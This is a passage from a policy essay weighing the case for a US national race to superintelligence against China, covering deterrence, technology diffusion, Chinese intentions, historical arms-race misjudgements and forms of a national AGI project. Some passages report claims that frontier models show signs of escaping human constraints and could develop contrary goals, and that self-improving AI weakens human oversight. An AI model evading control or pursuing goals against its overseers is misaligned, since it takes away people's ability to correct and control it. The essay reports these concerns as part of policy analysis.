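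A factor of 3.2 is a real advantage for a software company, but it can't be read as a ratio of national power. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale measures how much better one AI is than another. A rise of ten degrees on a thermometer means the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but AI tests lack such equal steps. They can usually rank two models, but they can't show that one is three times as capable. This point doesn't favour either side of the argument about dominance, because the same factor could reflect a trivial difference or a very large one. For some tasks, such as making a scientific breakthrough, what matters is whether an AI can succeed at all, and a small gain in score could mark that change.

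The same six-month lead looks quite small on Epoch AI's index. Epoch found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six months amounts to seven points. That is slightly less than the gap of about eight points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which would not let anyone with the newer model disarm a country that had only the older one.

The United States has led by at least four months for more than three years, and China is as secure from conquest as it was in 2023. Supporters of premise 1 therefore have to argue that the same lead will matter far more later. That may be true, but the evidence has to come from what superintelligence would make possible, because the size of today's gap provides very little. METR's figures would also miss a much larger lead inside a company's laboratory, because METR tests public models.

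Whether the leader could dominate probably depends on how long it has a decisive capability that its rival can neither match nor defend against. With a six-month lead, that period might last six months. Before it ended, the leader would have to invent the weapon, manufacture it in quantity, train people or machines to use it and decide to attack.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

In *Situational Awareness*, as summarised by LawAI, Aschenbrenner describes how superintelligent systems might use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons, which billions of tiny autonomous drones would then disable. The attacking state would be the only remaining nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex territory. LawAI's commentators are not sure he is wrong, but they think nuclear arsenals might be quite resilient.

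James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks nuclear weapons would keep the first state to build superintelligence from dominating its nuclear-armed rivals. His chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that until 1945 a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy cities even while losing on the battlefield, so a bigger army or economy no longer lets another state conquer it. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Fearon compares war between great powers before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear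 powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroys nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that AI could provide the first strike. The attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at once, along with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If an attack depends on 100 independent tasks, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 37 per cent. Assigning several weapons to each target could improve the odds, but the attacker would still not know what they were. Fearon thinks even a very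 advanced AI could not estimate them reliably, because there would be no real-world data to learn from.

The rival could also make an attack harder by building decoys, or by deciding by coin toss where to send its launchers, which no AI could predict without access to the coin. If new sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy navy. Cyberattacks might disable the rival's systems for launching its weapons, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so a physical attack would have to follow. States could also isolate those systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now.

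He considers a perfect missile defence even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and large numbers of them, mixed with decoys, could overwhelm a defence. A state could also deliver bombs without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, perhaps along existing drug-smuggling routes.

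Fearon accepts that AI could give a state advantages short of dominance. The first state to use it well on the battlefield might seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep. His example is China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks that an AI that could find every flaw in an enemy's networks, while protecting its own side's, could greatly strengthen conventional forces for a time. These would be serious losses for the United States and its partners, but the United States would still be an independent country with nuclear weapons.

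Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also think AI will probably not defeat a nuclear deterrent. In an interview with Rodriguez, they discussed three threats to deterrence: finding and destroying all of a rival's weapons, disabling its command networks and improving missile defence.

Many of Fearon's countermeasures take time, though. A navy can't move its submarines to a lake in a week, and a state that waited until its rival had superintelligence might find six months too short. Fearon himself says, when discussing conventional missiles, that having time to adjust would help the defender. But nuclear states have good reason to begin early. Officials in Beijing and Moscow can read Aschenbrenner's plan for disarming them, and many of the defences against it would also be useful against ordinary weapons.

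Rendall and colleagues object to a different part of Fearon's reasoning, his doubt about the value of trying to define something that people can't yet conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that asking whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them, since gorillas would not have thought of rifles.

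The objection is fair, and Fearon can't rule out a weapon that nobody has imagined. He admits that his argument fails if AI can control minds, for instance by turning a rival's generals without their knowledge, though he finds the idea fanciful. But he points out that assuming AI can do anything physics allows doesn't strengthen the case for racing. A system with godlike powers would be too dangerous to trust even to one's own government, whatever the safeguards, and the sensible policy would be to stop everyone from building it. Appealing to unimaginable weapons therefore makes premise 1 harder to refute, but it also makes winning much less attractive.

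### Whether invention matters more than use

A state could also lose its great-power status while keeping its nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways in which superintelligence might favour the first state to have it. One is a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every defence. The other is economic, with faster science and much more productive industry shifting the balance of power without any fighting. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses a broader test than total conquest. It would count China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party lost power or if the country stopped being a great power.

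Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives reasons to doubt that inventing a technology first would let a state dominate the others. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* studies technologies used across the whole economy, such as electricity and computing. He argues that they change the balance of power by spreading through many industries over decades, and that the countries best at spreading them gain most. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States rose to economic leadership by adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories, helped by a broad supply of trained mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in several important electronics industries, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding argues that the United States gained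 more because it trained many more people to use computers throughout the economy.

On this account, a government worried about China should watch hospitals, factories and technical colleges at least as closely as it watches which laboratory has the best model. A six-month lead in invention would matter little if adoption took twenty years. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that using AI will matter at least as much as inventing it.

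Superintelligence could break the pattern. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and learn new skills, but a superintelligent system might do much of the redesigning itself. A weapon that disarmed a rival would not have to spread through the economy at all, though somebody would still have to produce it. Fearon argues that the most important military effects of AI may go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that this depends on settling disputes between people and organisations as well as on good ideas. Machines are also much weaker at physical work than at programming. According to Caixin Global's account of the AI Index, published in April 2026, AI matched or exceeded people on many tests of science and coding, while robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real-world tasks. A country with brilliant designs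 could therefore lose much of its lead if its factories were slow to build them.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has tried to bring these possibilities into one framework. *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, sets out five mechanisms by which AGI might change the power and influence of the United States and China. Stokes concludes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. His framework also allows for either country to lose power as AGI develops, a possibility that premise 1 leaves out. The premise assumes that arriving first decides the outcome, but a state that arrives first could still use AGI badly or frighten other countries into working together against it.

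### Copying the leader

Even a large lead might not last if a rival can steal the leader's model weights, which fit on a few storage drives. Rendall and colleagues cite several analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Theft especially weakens the argument that an intelligence explosion would let one state dominate, since a rival that stole the weights halfway through could start its own explosion from the same point.

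Distillation is a slower way to catch up, but it does not require breaking into anything. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies are rapidly closing the gap by distilling its models without permission. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for them.

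Neither method gives the copier the leader's chips. If China stole the weights but had only a fifth of America's computing power, it would have an equally capable system but could run far fewer copies. It would fall behind again if the United States used its larger number of copies to build a better system. Theft would therefore weaken a lead but not always end it. Still, a state that raced ahead without good security could hand its rival the results of much of its research.

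### What the winner does next

Gwern Branwen, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, and asks, "Then what?" China's leaders would see what they had missed and start a crash programme, with the advantage of knowing that AGI can be built. The United States would have perhaps a year in which it alone had millions of AGIs, and Branwen wants advocates of racing to state what they would do with that year. The government could launch a huge hacking campaign against Chinese AI laboratories, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on mainland China. It could share or license the technology to placate China. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China's own systems arrived. Branwen does not accept "ask the AGIs" as an answer, because any plan they could carry out would probably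 be one the government was already unwilling to adopt.

The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and Branwen grants that this might in theory have preserved the monopoly. But the American government was never going to do it, so its four-year lead ended in a nuclear rivalry. It is hard to see why a government with a six-month lead in AI would be more ruthless.

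If the danger is that a rival will one day have superintelligence, a temporary lead removes it only if the leader uses the time to stop the rival from catching up. That means sabotaging or bombing another country's industry, or threatening to, and keeping that country permanently weaker. This is an act of domination, close to what people who make the race argument accuse China of planning. It may not bother someone who accepts the selfish reading of premise 3, on which a state would simply rather dominate than be dominated, but anyone who wants to race because domination is wrong would have to explain why it is acceptable here.

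A supporter of racing might answer that finishing first and doing nothing with the lead is still better than finishing second. By the time China had superintelligence, the United States would have it too, and neither could overpower the other. That seems right, but the United States would then be safe because the two sides were level, and a state could draw level without ever having been first. Racing would therefore protect the United States only against the possibility that China would get there first and be willing to use its lead quickly.

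Others think a leader could bargain from strength. It would offer China a share in new medicines, cheap energy and economic growth, and in return China would accept limits on its own programme that both sides could verify. Aschenbrenner and Amodei each proposed a version of this. Some would go further and give up part of the lead to get an agreement. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players who worried most about falling behind wanted the American government to hold back China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up absolute advantage for an entente with China.

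A bargain would be far better than air strikes, but it would be hard to reach if the lead were short. A rival six months behind could refuse the offer and within months get most of the benefits from its own systems. To give the rival a reason to accept, the leader would need either to offer something the rival could not soon make for itself or to threaten to stop it from trying. A bargain made under that threat would still be a form of domination, which the bargain was supposed to replace.

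The rival would also need to believe the promise. Once China had stopped its own programme, the United States would keep getting stronger, and nothing would oblige it to continue sharing. Fearon described this problem in a 1995 article on the causes of war, arguing that states sometimes fight because neither can bind itself to keep a bargain after the balance of power has shifted. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might enable countries to make binding commitments, though nobody has yet shown how. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, suggests building a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. If China could inspect such a system and confirm that it would refuse, an American offer to share would be much easier to believe. Before the system was finished, the US government would have to decide to give up the option of dominating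 China.

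## Is China trying to get there first?

Premise 2 holds that an adversary is trying to build superhuman AI first, or soon will. When people apply it to China, they often run together four claims:

1. China competes in AI.
2. Some Chinese developers are trying to build AGI.
3. The Chinese state directs a race to superintelligence.
4. The Chinese state means to use superintelligence to dominate other countries.

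Each claim is stronger than the one above it, so evidence for one may not support the next. A good Chinese chatbot shows that China competes, but Chinese companies would build one whether or not anyone in Beijing wanted superintelligence. Premise 2 is true only if the Chinese state is directing a race to AGI, or if Chinese companies are so close to AGI that the state could take over their work and finish it.

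### Competing in AI

China is clearly competing in AI. Its 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in the field by 2030. More recently, the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion. Amadori and colleagues cite that promise and a Reuters report that the government had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

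Chinese models are also good and cheap. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, an essay for a Beijing reading club, celebrates Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The three companies have published the models' weights. Zhou says the models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American models, in some cases less than a tenth.

A company that gives away its model weights can't be counting on them for a lasting monopoly, so releasing them is some evidence against a race for dominance, but not strong evidence. A company that is behind can win customers by giving its models away, and it could stop once it had a model worth keeping to itself.

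China's armed forces want AI too. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's open model Llama into a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions in the field. Such tools could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. But an army can use AI to pick targets or sort intercepted messages long before anyone has AGI, so military use is very weak evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence.

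### Companies that want AGI

The evidence that some Chinese developers seek AGI is now strong, and much of it dates from 2026. In July, Tang Jie, the co-founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), wrote to his staff about a plan called "Touch High", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). The company would concentrate its resources for two years on four things, which the Chinese technology outlet Zimubang (2026) lists as tasks that keep a model busy for hours or weeks, teams of AI agents that run themselves much as a company does, models that handle their own training, and safety. Tang thinks the first three stand between today's models and AGI. In November, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process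 that produces it, a critical path to AGI and had warned that it would make human oversight harder.

Tang is not alone. Alibaba's chief executive gave a keynote in September 2025 in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, described Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. In September 2026, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report that sets out five stages by which AI could come to improve itself without people, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

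Executives have commercial reasons to talk this way. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told NBC News that Alibaba was selling cloud services, and its share price rose sharply after the speech. Tang wrote his letter two days after Zhipu had sold HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) of new shares, money it has to spend by the end of 2027. But American companies also raise money by talking about AGI, and few people conclude that they aren't trying to build it. If Zhipu spends the money on models that train themselves, its motive for announcing the plan hardly matters.

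It is less clear what these companies think AGI would be. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacques Thibodeau (2026) suspects that they have come to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. On his view, they expect an extremely valuable product, not a weapon that would settle the balance of power. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, shows this attitude in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026). He isn't worried about being behind because he expects new opportunities to keep appearing. But he might have said that anyway, since his company was behind.

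### Whether the state directs a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case that China is not racing for dominance in his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He examines who tells the story of such a race and what they stand to gain from it, and compares the story with how people in China describe their own aims. He finds that almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the story is in the West. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

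His comparison with Chinese sources is the part of his method that bears on premise 2. He took it further in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China written with the independent researcher Kristy Loke. They report that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target. Most influential policy advisers think today's methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The government has instead worked to get AI into ordinary firms. When Zhipu and DeepSeek matched the performance of Western models in 2024, Beijing responded with the AI+ Initiative, which promotes adoption across the economy. He and Loke found no sign of a large investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

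They also argued that the actual race to AGI was between American companies. That claim is harder to defend now than it was in 2025, because Chinese laboratories have since announced plans for self-improving AI. Their finding about the state has held up better.

Party publications give a similar picture. In June 2026 the journal *Hongqi Wengao* published Yang Jianlei's *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026), which describes AI as a tool of production. Yang writes that people don't really want a second kind of mind, independent of their own, and he dismisses the panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. He sees China's strengths as its electricity supply, its complete range of industries, its data and the millions of factories where AI can learn from real problems. The article comes closest to proposing a state project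 when it invokes the "new whole-nation system", the party's term for concentrating the country's resources on a few chosen goals. But Yang wants the system to support long and risky basic research and to free China from foreign chips and software.

Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, attributes this outlook to China's history. Since 1978 its leaders have treated science as the fastest way out of poverty and weakness, and most citizens have seen it work. He argues that talk of a race hides how much China's relationship with technology differs from America's.

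### Choice or necessity

According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete in other ways, such as on efficiency and practical applications, because of Beijing's policy and the industry's constraints, above all a shortage of advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise describes China's strategy as different "by choice or by necessity". It adds that the argument against chatbots as the best route to advanced AI is partly self-serving.

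It matters which of these reasons is the main one. If China's leaders simply prefer better factories to superintelligence, they would use more chips to improve factories. But if they have settled for factories because they can't get the chips, a smuggling network or a breakthrough in domestic manufacturing might change their aims within a year or two. Yang's article supports both readings. He admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, but presents the shortage as an opportunity to abandon the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity.

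### Checking the commission's evidence

When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, Commissioner Jacob Helberg said that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply when Lovely asked him about the claim.

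Lovely then looked at China's 2017 plan, which set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030. He put that at about $190 billion in today's money, while a commercial forecast already expected China's AI market to reach $155 billion by then. Some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person in a single year. A government that expected anything close to that would be unlikely to have set a target only slightly above the market forecast.

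One critic objected that a plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, since nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI in between. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence was fairly convincing. That goes a bit too far, because the commission may have had secret intelligence it couldn't print, or may not have looked very hard. Still, his check shows that the best-known official recommendation for an AGI race gave the public no reason to believe China was in one.

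### What a secret programme would look like

All the evidence that the Chinese state isn't racing to build AGI comes from what China does and publishes openly. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't obviously trying to win "at any rate in public". They add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race.

The absence of visible signs should lower anyone's estimate of a secret programme, but not to zero. Suppose somebody starts by giving it a 20 per cent chance. They think a secret programme would stay invisible half the time, and that if there were no programme, outsiders would see nothing suspicious 95 per cent of the time. Then seeing nothing should bring the estimate down to

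(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 per cent. The drop would be much larger if a secret programme were very likely to give itself away. A programme big enough to overtake the American companies probably would, because it would need tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of China's best researchers.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that American intelligence agencies could look for a Chinese AGI project by monitoring how much power Chinese data centres draw from the grid, tracking chip smuggling and keeping lists of the most important companies and researchers. The paper also points out that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before, and warns that the leaders of an American project might take reckless risks if they wrongly believed a rival was close behind.

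A middle possibility is that the state directs nothing today but takes over later. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control. A party with that priority would not let a company be the sole owner of superintelligence, so Zhipu's ambitions could become the state's without any secret programme. The public evidence supports this version of premise 2 best. But the same priority gives the party a reason to be wary of building a system it might not be able to control.

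### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Most of the essay deals with deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. But in one sentence, which attracted attention abroad, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations during an intelligence explosion and might even threaten human survival.

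Thibodeau reports disagreement over what the passage signals. Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. They also disagree about how to translate *zhineng baofa*. The term can mean an intelligence explosion in the technical sense, with AI improving AI, but some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a burst of progress. The technical reading seems to make more sense in context, since the author has already described AI as able to improve itself and refers to goals that diverge from human ones.

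On 27 November the journal's website ran the passage again in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). The article is the first part of the essay under a new title, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its republication does show that nobody had made the editors withdraw the sentence after foreigners noticed it.

The essay does not propose slowing down. Its author wants AI to remain under human control at all times, but also wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The author would begin international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The party also has no single position on the danger. Five months before the essay, Yang called AI a mere tool in *Hongqi Wengao*, which comes from the same publishing house as *Qiushi*. In an interview that appeared as China Daily's *Superintelligence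 development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already told a People's Daily commentator that safety must come first, because superintelligence might turn out to be malevolent.

The essay gives reasons both to doubt premise 2 and to take it more seriously. An official who fears that an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction has an excellent reason not to start one. But the essay also weakens the argument that China will not race because people near the top of the party do not take such ideas seriously. Aschenbrenner forecast that China would race once its leaders understood what AGI meant. If they are beginning to understand it, his forecast will soon be tested.

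### What each side thinks the other wants

Almost no direct evidence supports the claim that China intends to use superintelligence to dominate. Advocates of racing infer this intention from how the Communist Party treats its own citizens and its neighbours. That record is a good reason not to want the party to have such power, but it doesn't show that the party plans to get it.

Chinese leaders publicly say the opposite. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, and Xinhua's commentary on the speech (2026) presents China as a provider of public goods to poorer countries. Any government would say this, even one secretly planning to dominate, so the speech is very weak evidence. China's release of open models is stronger evidence because it gives something away.

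Several Chinese writers think the United States is trying to hold its rivals back. Cai Cuihong, the deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, told the news site Guancha that three successive American administrations had all assumed that China is their most important competitor in AI. The *Qiushi* essay criticizes "certain countries" for imposing round after round of export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng is cautiously optimistic about China's AI industry, which he considers more resilient than American AI companies, but gloomier about AI's effects on societies and humanity.

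Zhou believes the American government is increasing its control over the AI industry. His evidence includes the Treasury secretary's efforts to have leading companies place about 5 per cent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government, the $500 billion Stargate plan for data centres, and foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in Iran. He also concludes that Washington is divided over who should control AI, because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

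Even if these facts are all correct, a suspicious reader in Beijing could wrongly conclude from them that the United States has a national AGI project. American analysts can make the same mistake when they infer a Chinese race to AGI from bank loans, military papers and company speeches. Each side would see the other's mistake as proof of hostile intentions.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

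Many of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had fled Nazism, and they believed Germany was probably ahead. They had good reasons. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, had stayed in Germany. Einstein told Roosevelt in a 1939 letter that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

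The German army decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and handed most of the research to a civilian council. The scientists who continued never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team managed in Chicago in December 1942. In late 1944, an American military mission called Alsos, which followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear scientists, seized papers in Strasbourg. The Americans learned from them that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

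Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and the Manhattan Project did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By then the project had a new purpose, to end the war with Japan, and some officials also hoped it would impress the Soviet Union. Starting the project was reasonable given what people knew in 1941, but it continued without the fear that had justified it.

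Fears of a "missile gap" were based on better information but ended in much the same way. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. American intelligence estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could field 100 of them in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

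The missile gap was in America's favour. In 1961 the United States had dozens of operational intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had about four. President Eisenhower had doubted the alarming estimates of Soviet strength because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he couldn't explain why without revealing the flights. Satellite pictures confirmed his doubts. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, and by September the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The American build-up continued anyway. Kennedy had already sped up production of the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

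Lovely compares the talk of an AGI race to the missile gap. The comparison fits the commission's report, because in both cases officials treated what a rival might do as what it was doing. It fits Chinese companies less well, because they have said they are trying to build AGI.

### A secret programme that was real

American analysts have also underestimated a rival's progress. The CIA thought in 1949 that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. An estimate dated 20 September, three weeks after the first Soviet test, still gave 1953.

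A worse mistake concerned biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The following year the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed them. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked there on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but several prominent Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to end, but Western governments have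 never been sure that all the work stopped.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical support for people who worry about a hidden Chinese project. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, broke it on an enormous scale and concealed this for more than 15 years. But Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. So the Soviet programme, which outsiders had underestimated, was partly the result of an exaggerated belief about what the Americans were doing.

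The American mistake also did less harm than one might expect. An American anthrax arsenal would have done little to protect Americans from a Soviet one, since vaccines, antibiotics and early detection were much more useful and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Whether this holds for superintelligence depends on premise 1. If only another superintelligence could protect a country, missing a rival's programme would be disastrous.

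Four famous cases can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals, because historians remember the spectacular errors. But the cases do suggest which kinds of weapons programme are easy to miss. Missiles needed launch sites that satellites could photograph, while a biological weapons plant could look like any other factory that grew bacteria. An AGI project's data centres and power lines would be hard to hide, but satellites couldn't photograph a new training method that made each chip ten times as useful. American agencies could therefore be fairly confident about how much computing power China had and still be wrong about how China was using it.

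In both cases of overestimation, the programme that fear had started continued after better intelligence arrived. By the time Alsos reported, the Manhattan Project had a new enemy, and the missile programme had contracts, bases and a president who had campaigned on it. A government that began a national AGI project because of China would need to decide at the outset what evidence would make it slow down, and to give that decision to people whose careers did not depend on the project.

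## One government project or several developers

Premise 4 is that a national project raises the chance of being first. The United States already has several companies at the frontier of AI, so a government project would have to do better than they would on their own.

The Manhattan Project had no companies to compete with, so the American government sped up the work by paying for it. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put the cost at about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion today. According to *Soft Nationalization*, an article from the research group Convergence Analysis, the AI industry already has more than $1 trillion of private funding. A government project would mostly reorganise that industry, which can slow work down as easily as speed it up.

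### What a project could look like

A national AGI project could take at least three forms. They differ most in who controls the model weights and so decides who may copy, run or alter the model.

| Form | Who owns the developers | Who controls the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The state | A government agency, and ultimately the president |
| Merged public-private venture | The companies and the state, on terms they would have to negotiate | The venture, at a guarded site, with the government deciding who gets access |
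| Private firms under security rules and contracts | Private shareholders | Each company, within limits the government sets on storage, release and export |

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, describe a version of full nationalisation that would split each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and anyone who wanted more could leave. The most important models could become open. If that meant publishing the weights, nobody would control them, and a Chinese laboratory could download them. The plan might serve the public well, but it would do little to help the US win a race.

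Aschenbrenner's joint venture between the companies and the Pentagon is an example of the merged form. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an allied version. The United States, its allies and the companies would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and later merge the remaining projects into it. They would then seek agreements with their adversaries. All the largest training runs would take place at heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks such a partnership would be more legitimate, and harder to misuse, than a project belonging to one company or one country. The partners would still have to decide whether an ally got its own copy of the weights or only a say in how the Americans used theirs.

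In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse explains how a president might be able to force AI developers to merge without formally nationalising them. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts that national defence requires, and can control who gets essential materials and services. A government that claimed all the chips needed for the largest training runs would effectively ban everyone else from attempting one. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts whose consent the project would need before training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions.

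Private firms under security rules are the closest of the three arrangements to what the United States has now. *Soft Nationalization* lists 13 groups of measures the government could use, including monitoring laboratories, vetting their customers, imposing cybersecurity rules and buying shares. It forecasts that officials will add such measures gradually and take companies over only as a last resort, because the measures can give officials the control they want without the legal and political fight that a takeover would bring. These arrangements become a national AGI project only when they let the government direct the work as well as restrict it.

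Officials can restrict access to a developer's models without owning the company. In June 2026, according to a Reuters report reproduced in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026), the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for everybody, and said officials had given no specific details of their concern. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that company and state control will grow more alike as developers come to treat their best models as high-risk capabilities.

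Such orders can also slow the companies down. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before rivals catch up. Every week of delay shortens that period, and no company builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a short list of approved customers. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) accuses the Trump administration of wavering that summer between two incompatible beliefs, that AI is dangerous enough to hold back and that the country must develop it as fast as possible.

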